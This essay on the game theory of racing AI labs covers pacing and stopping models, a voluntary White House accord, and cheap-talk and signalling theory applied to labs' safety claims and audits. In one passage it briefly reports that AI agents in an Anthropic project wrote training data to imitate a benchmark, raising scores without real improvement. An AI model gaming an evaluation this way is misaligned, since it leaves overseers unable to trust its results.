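A lab that holds back out of caution loses ground unless its rivals hold back too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination should be hard for labs that would all prefer to slow down.

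The Armstrong model can't show when rivals slow down together and when they race, because its teams choose once and never react to one another. The economists Fudenberg and Koh have built two models in which labs do react.

### Keeping level with a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models two labs that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A lab's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable lab is at or below the threshold. When that lab is above it, there is a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster arrives if none has happened yet. The hazard stays the same or grows as the lab moves further above the threshold, and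 a disaster permanently ends both labs' profits.

Each lab earns a profit of e^(αA − βB) per period, where A is its own capability and B its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both labs earn more when they advance together. Labs discount future profits at rate r.

If both labs pace, they develop at speed g, stay exactly on the threshold and never face any danger. If both race, they develop at speed 1 and move 1 − g further above the threshold each period.

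An example with invented numbers shows when labs would slow down together and when they would race. A period is a quarter of a year, α is 10%, β is 4%, r is 8% and g is 0.5. The hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both labs slow from full speed to half speed, each loses 5 points of profit growth from its own slower progress and regains 2 points because its rival hurts it less. Slowing together therefore reduces each lab's profit growth by 3 points a quarter, which is worthwhile if the hazard is at least 3%. A leading lab that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full 5 points, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 5%.

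In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The table gives each lab's total payoff as a multiple of its current quarterly profit.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a quarter | 20 | 25 | Racing only |
| 4% a quarter | 20 | 16.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% a quarter | 20 | 12.5 | Pacing only |

In this model, the labs race even when the hazard is 2% a quarter, or roughly an 8% chance of disaster each year. A disaster costs them only their future profits. Labs that also cared about the harm to everyone else would start slowing down together at lower hazards.

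At 4%, both labs would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops. But if each expects the other to race, racing is the best response. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down to let its rival catch up, while the rival never slows, ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The model doesn't predict which of the two outcomes real labs would reach.

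Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, since labs give up less speed by matching it. If the threshold in the example rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall from 3% and 5% to 1.2% and 2%. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with distance, because the worst danger in a race comes late. (Fudenberg and Koh handle a growing hazard by finding the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable and comparing it with the cutoffs.) But if the hazard grows in proportion to distance, a racing equilibrium can survive even when safety research advances almost as fast as the labs can.

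### Progress that rivals can't see

The threat to race works only if labs notice when a rival stops going slowly. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between when a lab reaches a capability and when it deploys the resulting model, which is when its rival first sees it. A lab that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead of 1 − g for every period of the lag, and its rival responds too late to undo it.

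How much lag the labs can tolerate depends on the hazard. In the invented example, pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff, however short the lag. At a hazard of 3.2%, just above that cutoff, pacing is possible with a lag of up to about two quarters, and at 4%, up to about 13 quarters. At 5% or more, pacing is an equilibrium whatever the lag. Hidden progress therefore matters most when labs think the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. An outside evaluator who reported on labs' internal models would shorten the lag.

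In this version, only deployed models earn profits or create danger. A real lab could deploy a hidden model internally, which could cause harm during the lag and also benefit the lab sooner.

### Pacing to a threshold that labs only believe in

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both labs know where the safety threshold is, but labs with a validation backlog may not. The rest of this subsection extends the model to that case as an illustration, using the same numbers as before.

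Suppose AI agents produce safety claims so quickly that both labs believe the threshold rises at 0.8 a quarter, while validation would confirm a rise of only 0.5. The labs pace faithfully at 0.8. After ten quarters their capability has risen by 8 units and real safety by 5, so they stand 3 units above the real threshold although neither has broken the pace. (If only a third of the excess claims were false, the gap would be 1 unit.)

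Both labs think they face no danger. At a true hazard of 4% per quarter, the chance of a disaster over those ten quarters is 33%, the same as if they had raced, because the hazard in this example doesn't depend on distance. If the hazard instead grew by 2 percentage points for each unit above the threshold, the chance would be 26%, compared with 39% for racing. In that case, pacing to a false threshold helps somewhat, but much less than the labs think.

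If the labs find the error late, they may not return to pacing. They would have to pause for six quarters for real safety to catch up, facing the hazard throughout. With a constant hazard of 4%, that pause followed by pacing is worth 14 times current quarterly profit to each lab, while continuing to race is worth 16.7 times. A joint pause is the better choice only if the gap is less than 1.4 units, and the gap reaches that size in less than five quarters. If validation takes longer than that, the labs would no longer want to correct the mistake by the time they found it.

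False claims can also change whether labs slow down together. Dividing the hazard by 1 − g makes it easier to compare several errors at once. In this example, labs race if the result is below 6%, can either race or slow down between 6% and 10%, and can't sustain racing above 10%.

| What both labs believe | Speed of safety (g) | Hazard | Hazard ÷ (1 − g) | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
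| The truth | 0.5 | 4% | 8% | Racing or pacing |
| Safety rises faster than it does | 0.8 | 4% | 20% | Pacing only |
| The hazard is lower than it is | 0.5 | 2% | 4% | Racing only |
| Both of these errors | 0.8 | 1.5% | 7.5% | Racing or pacing |

An understated hazard is enough to put the labs in the racing-only region. Each lab then expects racing to be worth 25, but it is really worth 16.7, less than the 20 it could have had by pacing. An overstated speed of safety makes the labs more willing to pace, but they pace to the wrong line. So a lab or government that saw rivals slowing down together couldn't infer that they were safe.

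Pacing can break down even if the labs don't make the same error. If lab A believes the threshold rises at 0.8 and lab B correctly believes 0.5, lab A is 1.2 units ahead after a year. Lab A thinks it has kept its promise, but lab B sees a rival exceeding the agreed pace and, if it carries out the threat meant to sustain pacing, starts to race.

### When a lab that stops can't restart

The earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, treats danger and stopping differently. Each lab advances at full speed until it stops permanently. The danger comes from developing the technology and ends once both labs have stopped, but they keep profiting from what they have built.

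If each lab sees immediately when the other stops, neither passes the capability level at which the hazard equals the profit growth from a lab's own progress. At that level, a lab would stop even if its rival never advanced again. With α = 10% and β = 4% as before, suppose the hazard starts at 2% and grows continuously at 20% a quarter. It reaches 10% after about eight quarters, and both labs stop then, each knowing that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue. Both would have preferred to stop together after about five and a half quarters, when the hazard reached 6%, but each gains by going on a little longer than its rival.

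If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, a lab that stops first earns less while its rival pulls ahead, and it faces the danger of its rival's research until the rival notices. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither lab ever stops and disaster is certain. With a constant hazard of 12% and the example's other numbers, this equilibrium exists when the average delay exceeds 7.5 quarters. Equilibria in which both labs stop can exist at the same delays, so slow detection makes endless racing possible but not inevitable. When detection is fast, each lab would still rather stop second, but the labs continue only slightly past the stopping point.

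### Why faster detection can make things worse

Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust. Each lab thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Trust is the probability that the rival is the ordinary, rational type.

Under these conditions, labs can stop together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster detection helps a lab that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it undermines an agreed date, because a lab can keep going past the date and stop only once it learns that its rival has stopped. This gives the lab a small lead if the rival stopped on time, and keeps it from falling behind if the rival didn't. The sooner the news arrives, the less the lab loses by waiting.

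The table applies their formulas to the example with a 12% hazard.

| Average time to notice a stop | Trust needed to stop at an agreed time | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 quarters | 70% | No level is enough |
| 5 quarters | 78% | 79% |
| 2 quarters | 88% | 53% |

Suppose two rational labs each put 75% trust in the other. If detection takes ten quarters, that level of trust is intermediate, so the labs can stop together, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. If detection takes five quarters, the same trust is too low for the labs to stop together or for one to stop first, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. If detection takes two quarters, the same trust is high enough for one lab to stop first, and the chance that two rational labs race forever is at most 14%. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy a working agreement, and only a larger improvement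 would replace it with something better.

Fudenberg and Koh's example shows the same pattern at a trust of only about 8% (they express it as odds of 0.09). Their labs can no longer sustain an agreed stop when the average delay falls below about 2.3 periods, and they can't rely on stopping first until it falls below about 0.6. So little trust is enough because the hazard is extreme, with a disaster arriving after one period on average. At a hazard of 12% a quarter, the labs need far more trust.

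In the model, a rival that never stops is irrational. A lab that sincerely believed a false safety claim would behave in much the same way, because it would see no danger. On this reading, a lab has to trust its rival's evidence as well as its rationality, and many unvalidated claims would lower that trust.

The model assumes that stopping is final, so it fits poorly for a lab that delays a training run and starts it two months later. If labs could restart, the limit on how far they race would no longer hold, and Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could sustain either a longer race or an earlier stop. They also consider a danger that persists after development ends. Stopping then depends on how fast the hazard is growing, not on how high it is. If the hazard rises by 1.5 percentage points a quarter, a lab in the example would stop at 4% but keep going at 12%, because by then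 it has less future profit to protect.

### How much faster do competing labs go?

Neither of these models gives a realistic estimate of how much time is lost to competition. The economist Li Gan tries to provide one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, from November 2026. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

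Labs that do research more slowly reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from then on, but they also spend more months exposed to that risk. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If no catastrophe happens, each lab keeps a business of fixed value and one of them wins a commercial prize, with better odds for labs that finish earlier.

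Many of the inputs are assumptions, including the headline figure for how fast competing labs go.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Same scenario |
| Chance after a 12-month pause | 40% | Same scenario, where it describes a regime of safety cases; Gan applies it to a pause |
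| Number of labs | 3 | Same scenario |
| Racing labs' research share | 50% | Imposed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of total industry value | Half | Assumed |
| Monthly discount rate | 0.25% | Assumed |
| Effect of a one-year head start | Multiplies the odds against a rival by 2.5 | Fitted so that racing labs choose 50% |

The calculation also covers a common rule that sets one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule, the takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6% instead of 75%.

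Whether labs slow down or race depends on how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard for them to accept it. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers the total hazard over the takeoff period by at least 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, so discounting alone triples its requirement to 0.0075. It also requires a further reduction of 0.075 to make up for its worse odds of winning the prize. The total is about 0.083, or 33 times what the common rule requires. With N labs, the requirement is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much each month of head start matters, and π is the prize's share of industry value.

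### The prize and the shared danger

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Racing, each lab counting all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

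Removing the prize for being early would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to its level under the common rule. If each lab were first made to count all the hazard it adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the prize would then close only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger acts as though every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

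Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the gap and the shared danger 35%. This split depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25% instead of 75%, the prize explains 44% and the shared danger explains the larger part. If it is below about 12%, no value of a head start can make labs choose the 50% share, because discounting and the shared danger alone push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

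The result depends heavily on how much a head start is worth, which nobody has measured well. If it mattered half as much as assumed, racing labs would take 29 months to finish, with a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it mattered twice as much, they would reach the model's upper limit on research and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. The frequent changes of leader over the past few years could mean that a head start is worth little, or that labs expect the final head start to be worth a great deal.

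The common rule's 69 months also needs some caution. A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete stop, and the labs still finish because computing power keeps doubling, growing about 2,900-fold over that time. Companies would be unlikely to keep buying chips at that rate if they could hardly use them for research, though in the model they can still sell the computing power to customers.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab adopts the rule's share, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement when the rule binds all three labs. With a smaller prize, one lab's restraint could instead make its rivals speed up.

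Gan finds one way to get labs to move at the common rule's speed without imposing the rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, they would all work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, so the prize would no longer be a reason to hurry. And since each lab's research would move everyone's frontier, each would weigh the whole danger against its own gain from finishing sooner. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, labs can know each other's capabilities but not copy them, and that knowledge often makes the race more dangerous. Publication would work less well in practice, because a delayed release gives the publishing lab a head start, labs would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

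Gan's model also suggests how an inflated safety claim would affect the risk of catastrophe, though he doesn't apply it this way. If safety research were 25% more productive, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 66%. If labs believed this because of unvalidated claims, but safety research was no more productive than before, they would still choose 61% and expect a 66% chance of catastrophe, while the real chance would be between 75% and 79%.

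### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

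The accord does not limit how fast labs develop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Gan concludes that in his model the accord would not slow the race, since each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. This follows almost directly from the model's setup, in which labs choose their own speed and the accord doesn't limit it. His estimate of what the audits could achieve is more informative. If they led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Labs would use part of the added safety to go faster,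 raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would lower the chance to about 4%.

Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail, because each lab would gain by breaking it. In his model, labs choose their research share once and can't respond when a rival changes course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, labs can respond, so at intermediate hazards a pledge without penalties could hold if it convinced each lab that the others would pace. The pledge would need to name a speed, and labs would need to see whether rivals were keeping to it. The accord's external auditors could in principle provide some of that information, but the companies didn't agree to make the audit results public.

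## When does a safety claim tell a rival anything?

Without published audits, labs will learn about each other's safety mostly from what each one chooses to announce. A lab might announce that its system is safe, or that some step is dangerous and everyone should slow down. How much a rival should believe either announcement depends on what the lab would have announced if the opposite were true. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in hiring, used-car sales and company accounts.

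### Why "our system is safe" can carry no information

A message is cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) show when such a message can be believed, using the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer has one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that doesn't suit her ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

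There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which talk carries no information. If the employer ignores Sally, she has no reason to make what she says depend on the truth, and if it doesn't depend on the truth, the employer is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction when Sally has no reason to lie, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. When Sally wants the better-paid job regardless, her talk can't tell the employer anything.

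A lab's announcement that "our system is safe" usually tells its rivals little, because a careless lab has reason to say the same. In the Armstrong model, losing to a careful rival is less bad than losing to a careless one, so a team that thinks its rival is careful has less reason to cut its own precautions. Every lab therefore gains if its rivals think it is careful, whether or not it is. Customers and regulators also respond better to a lab they think is careful.

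Some labs may still report honestly, announcing that a model is safe only when their evidence supports it, while others announce it regardless. Suppose a rival gives a model a 60% chance of being safe before hearing the announcement. As in the earlier example, unvalidated evidence supports a safety claim for 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, while validated evidence does so for 99% and 5%. The table shows how confident the rival should be after the announcement. All numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.

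| Share of labs that report honestly | Evidence is unvalidated | Evidence is validated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Half | 69% | 74% |
| All | 83% | 97% |

If every lab reports honestly, validation adds 14 points to the rival's confidence. If half do, it adds only 5 points, so a lab that checks its claims for weeks does little to convince its rival.

### How much a biased warning can convey

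Labs' interests often partly overlap, since a disaster would hurt them all. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and prefers a somewhat different response to it than the receiver does. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the true value. The more similar their preferences are, the more informative the reports can be.

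To apply this to a warning, suppose lab A knows how dangerous a new training method is on a scale from 0 to 100. Lab B doesn't know the value and considers every one equally likely. B wants its level of precaution to match the danger. A wants B's level to be 10 points higher than the danger, because extra precautions slow B down. Each lab's loss grows with the square of the distance between B's actual level and the level that lab prefers.

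A wants B's precautions to be 10 higher than the true danger, so if B believed exact figures, A would add 10 to each of them. B would learn to subtract 10, and A would respond by adding 20, so exact figures can't be credible. But A can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. B takes precautions of 15 if it hears "below 30" and 65 if it hears "above 30". If the true danger is 20, A wants B to choose 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, A does better by truthfully saying "below 30".

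| Extra precaution A wants from B | Ranges A can distinguish | Typical error in B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 6 points |
| 5 points | 3 | 13 points |
| 10 points | 2 | 18 points |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 29 points |

At 25 points B learns nothing from A's claim, so its error is the same as if A had stayed silent. A warning from a close competitor should therefore influence a lab less than the same warning from a university or from a company that has left the race. AI agents can easily produce a risk estimate to one decimal place, but a sceptical rival would learn no more from "3.2%" than from "low".

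The model also assumes that A knows the true danger. A lab that relays an unchecked claim may be sincere but wrong, so B has to allow for A's possible mistakes as well as its motives.

### "This is dangerous, slow down"

A lab that warns its rivals often also promises to hold back if they do. Farrell and Rabin suggest asking whether the speaker would want to keep such a promise if the other side believed it, and whether the speaker would want the other side to believe it only if the speaker meant it.

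In the earlier two-lab table, where the expected loss from an accident was 3, a promise to wait fails on both counts. Each lab does better by proceeding whatever the other does, so it would break its promise. It would also want its rival to wait whether or not it planned to wait itself.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a harder case in 1990, in which each player would keep its promise if the other believed it. Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with two hunters who can catch a stag only together. The table applies the hunters' payoffs to two labs, with lab A's result first.

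| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Lab A races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If lab A promises to hold back and expects lab B to do so, A gets 9 by holding back and 8 by racing, so it would keep its promise. But A wants B to hold back even if A plans to race, because A then gets 8 instead of 7. A would make the same promise either way, so Aumann concluded that B learns nothing from it. A lab in this position should hold back only if it is at least 87.5% sure that its rival will.

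In the pacing model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both labs prefer mutual pacing to a race at intermediate hazards, but each benefits from its rival's restraint whatever it does itself. Farrell and Rabin describe a similar case in which one company tells another, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine". Each company would keep to the deal if the other threatened to end it after any cheating, but a company that planned to cheat would also make the offer. They add that the offer becomes credible if the punishment leaves a cheater sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated.

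### What people do with promises

Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help in Aumann's game anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 people, mostly students, at a university in Barcelona. In each round, one player in a pair could tell the other in writing which option they intended to choose. When players sent the message before choosing, 86% of pairs reached the outcome that was best for both. Without messages, 13% to 21% did, depending on the payoffs. After a promise to cooperate, both sides cooperated about 94% of the time, so believing a promise was the better choice in this experiment.

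Charness also ran a version in which each player did better by not cooperating, whatever the other did. Players promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only about one in ten of them did. Talk therefore helps when each lab wants to stop if the other does, but does very little when each would rather continue regardless.

Even where talk helps, the size of the effect varies. Charness describes an experiment by Clark and others in which players of an Aumann game promised to cooperate 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. The same researchers found 77% cooperation in a game where a player who didn't cooperate gained nothing from the other's cooperation. That comparison supports Aumann, and it is bad news for labs, because a lab that races gains customers when its rival slows down.

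Timing also seems to matter. When Charness made players commit to a choice before writing their message, the results weren't dramatically different from those with no messages. In *Believing When Credible*, Schlag and Vida (2020) find in a theoretical model that credibility depends on when players talk. A lab's promise to delay a training run is probably more believable before the lab has decided whether to start. After that, the promise would only describe a decision that rivals can't see.

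The players in Barcelona were anonymous and earned about $10 each, so companies with billions of dollars at stake may not be as honest. Labs can also agree that somebody should hold back but disagree about who. Farrell (1987) modelled companies deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Talking helped them coordinate, but not completely if their interests conflicted even slightly.

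### When a report costs more to fake

A costly signal persuades because sending it wouldn't be worthwhile if the message were false. *Signaling Games* (2007) traces the idea in economics to Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. In that model, employers can't see ability, but able people find education easier, so a degree can reveal ability even if its holder learned nothing useful.

Safety reports could work the same way. Suppose being believed is worth 5 units of effort to either lab. A careful lab has already run the tests and kept the records, so a thorough report takes it 2 units. A careless lab would need 8 units to do the work from scratch or fake it convincingly. The careful lab gains 3 by writing the report and the careless lab would lose 3, so only the careful lab writes one.

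Now suppose AI agents cut these costs to 0.5 and 1. The careful lab gains 4.5 from a report and the careless lab gains 4. Both write reports, so a rival who reads them can't tell the labs apart.

| | Cost to a careful lab | Cost to a careless lab | Who writes a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 8 | Careful lab only |
| With AI | 0.5 | 1 | Both |
| With AI, report six times as thorough | 3 | 6 | Careful lab only |

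Readers could respond by demanding much more evidence, as in the last row. The careful lab then pays 3, more than it paid before AI made reports cheaper, and its rivals have six times as much to read. To keep a careless lab from copying it, a report has to cost that lab at least 5. Before AI, a report cost the careful lab a quarter of what it cost the careless one, so even a shorter report costing the careful lab 1.25 would have been enough. With AI it costs half as much, so the careful lab has to spend at least 2.5. If agents made reports equally cheap for both labs, no amount of detail would let readers tell them apart.

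Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses student essays as an example of a signal that AI has weakened. University teachers used to treat an essay as evidence that a student had learned the material. Once ChatGPT could write a passable essay from a prompt, the essay stopped being good evidence, although its text might be no different. Rosenstock prefers signals that are hard to send unless they are true. Gazelles that leap high when they see a predator show their agility, which is difficult to fake, while harmless frogs can mimic the bright colours of poisonous ones.

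Rosenstock also expects signals to weaken once people reward them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. If regulators approve models that score high on a particular honesty test, labs have a reason to raise the score without making their models more honest. In the Anthropic project, the agents that wrote training data to imitate a benchmark did this on a small scale.

An expensive signal isn't necessarily informative. A lab that delays a release by a month gives up revenue, but a careless lab would lose about as much, so the delay may show only that the lab could afford it. Stopping work after issuing a warning can be more informative, because a lab gives up less by stopping if it believes the work is dangerous. Suppose a lab gains 4 if its rival pauses, and loses 6 by stopping its own work if it thinks the work is safe, but only 1 if it thinks the work is dangerous. If it warns its rival and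 stops, and the rival pauses, it gains 3 overall if it believes the warning and loses 2 if it doesn't. The rival still has to see that the lab has stopped, and a lab that sincerely believes a false alarm would stop too.

### Evidence a lab can withhold but not fake

Labs sometimes have evidence that a reader can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such evidence to two 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In their models, people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Economists call this verifiable disclosure.

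When labs can publish validated safety scores, even those with low scores may have reason to do so, an effect known as unravelling. Suppose five labs have scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and everyone knows this list but not which lab has which score. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume that each scores 50, the average. The labs with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. The average of the silent labs then falls to 30, so the lab with 50 publishes. That leaves an average of 20, so the lab with 30 publishes too. Only the lab with 10 has no reason to publish, and outsiders can infer its score from its silence. Silence should therefore count heavily against a lab that could have published.

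But publishing can hurt a lab, for instance if the evidence helps a rival build faster. If the harm to each lab is equivalent to losing 25 points, the labs with 90 and 70 still publish, but the lab with 50 doesn't, because publishing would leave it with 25 and outsiders credit silent labs with 30. Silence is then weaker evidence of a bad score, since a silent lab may have a mediocre score or a secret worth keeping. For example, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment was unfavourable.

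One lab's disclosure can also change how much its rivals disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider several senders with information for the same audience. Under some conditions, when the others reveal more, each sender reveals more if concealing information is costly and less if disclosing it is costly. If publishing safety evidence is costly for labs, one lab's openness may therefore lead its rivals to publish less. A rule that penalized concealment could have the opposite effect.

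### How a validation backlog hides bad results

Unravelling also requires outsiders to know that a lab has evidence. In 1985, Ronald Dye showed that unravelling can fail when investors don't know whether a company's managers have any information to disclose. A manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. A lab with an unfavourable validation result can do the same if outsiders can't tell whether it did any validation.

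The next table works through an example. A lab that validates its claim gets a score between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and can publish it or hide it. A lab that hasn't validated its claim has no score to publish and can't prove that it has none. Outsiders give every silent lab the average score of all silent labs.

| Share of labs that validate | Score outsiders give a silent lab | Share of validated results that stay hidden | Average gain from validating |
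|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 50 points |
| 90% | 24 | 24% | 29 points |
| 50% | 41 | 41% | 17 points |
| 20% | 47 | 47% | 14 points |

If staff can check only 20 of every 100 claims that agents produce, the lab could hide nearly half of the results of those checks without losing credibility. The fewer claims staff can check, the less suspicious it looks when the lab doesn't report a result.

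Validation is also worth less to a lab when few others do it. If it costs the equivalent of 20 points, a lab gains from validating when 90% of labs do so and loses when 50% do. The turning point is at about two thirds. Below it, the number of labs that validate would tend to shrink, and above it, to grow. (This counts only what outsiders think of the lab. A lab also validates to avoid accidents.)

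The claims in this example are either unvalidated or validated beyond doubt, but real checks vary in rigour. A lab can publish a favourable review by a second copy of its own model and call it validation, so outsiders would need to know how independent the check was before they could conclude anything from it.

### Why careful labs may go unrewarded

George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, explains what happens when sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price that reflects an average car, which is too little for owners of good cars, so those owners withdraw. The average quality of the cars left drops, the price falls, and more owners withdraw.

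Labs with unchecked evidence face a version of this problem. Suppose customers would pay 10 for a model whose safety claims the lab has validated and 4 for one whose claims it hasn't, and validation costs the lab 4. If customers can tell the two apart, a lab keeps 6 if it validates and 4 if it doesn't, so labs validate. If customers can't, both models sell for the same price, and a lab always keeps 4 more by skipping validation. Once customers realise this, they pay only 4, and every lab keeps less than the 6 it would have kept if customers could see the difference. Good sellers leave Akerlof's market, but a careful lab could instead stay and stop checking.

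Even customers who would pay more for a safer model can't reward safety if they can't tell which model is safer. They soon notice if a model invents facts about their own work, but can hardly notice a small difference between models in the chance of causing a disaster. Regulators have the same difficulty if they approve models based on reports that careless labs can write as well as careful ones.

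Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a related problem in how people use AI. AI systems can produce work that looks competent without being accurate, so users have to check it, which is harder the less they know about the subject. Hila accepts the argument that companies should want to disclose quality, but thinks AI companies can instead increase usage with fluent, confident and flattering answers. If most users accept AI work without checking it, those who check fall behind because they are slower. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would be better off if everyone checked.

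Labs that compete on speed resemble users who do, but Hila's paper covers only individual users. Its argument is theoretical, and it doesn't measure how often users check or how much they lose by checking. Hila also suggests that some users will keep checking, because some people care more about accuracy or understanding than about output, and institutions can require checks.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) applies the problem to AI developers. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Google and several universities, defined verifiable claims as statements precise enough to be shown false, for which people can bring evidence and arguments. Many developers' claims are too vague for that. For example, a promise to act in a way that "aligns with society's interests" would be hard to refute. The paper also points out that rapid development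 leaves less time to state, defend and evaluate claims.

One question Brundage and colleagues want AI developers to be able to answer is whether competitors will "follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". They think competition could push developers who can't answer it to sacrifice safety. They compare this with arms control, where a state that can't verify another's compliance may assume the other is cheating and start cheating too. AI developers could react the same way to safety claims they can't verify, even if all the claims were true.

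Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some important claims can't be verified, and that verification wouldn't be enough by itself. Governments or standards bodies would still have to give developers a reason to behave well. A lab that could prove its rival was reckless might respond by racing harder.

### Does reputation keep labs honest?

Labs deal with the same rivals, customers and regulators for years, and someone who catches a lab in a false claim will trust its next one less. That risk can make a claim credible even when a false one would be just as easy to make, which is a serious objection to treating safety claims as cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin also observe that people lie less than game theory predicts. A lab's researchers may refuse to sign a report they think is false.

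How well reputation works depends on how soon errors come to light. Suppose credibility is worth 2 to a lab every quarter, and the lab discounts the future at 8% a quarter, as in the pacing example. Losing credibility immediately is then equivalent to losing 25 today. The last column of the table gives the expected loss of credibility from skipping validation, assuming that validation cuts the chance that a claim is false from 20% to 5%, as in the earlier base case.

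| When others discover a false claim | Cost of a deliberate lie | Expected cost of skipping validation |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 25 | 3.8 |
| After one year | 18.2 | 2.7 |
| After three years | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| After one year, with a 50% chance | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

If a lie is worth 15 to the lab, reputation prevents it as long as others would certainly discover it within about 19 months. Carelessness is harder to prevent, because a lab that skips validation will probably be right anyway. If skipping validation saves the equivalent of 3, the lab validates only if others would certainly discover a false claim within about 8 months.

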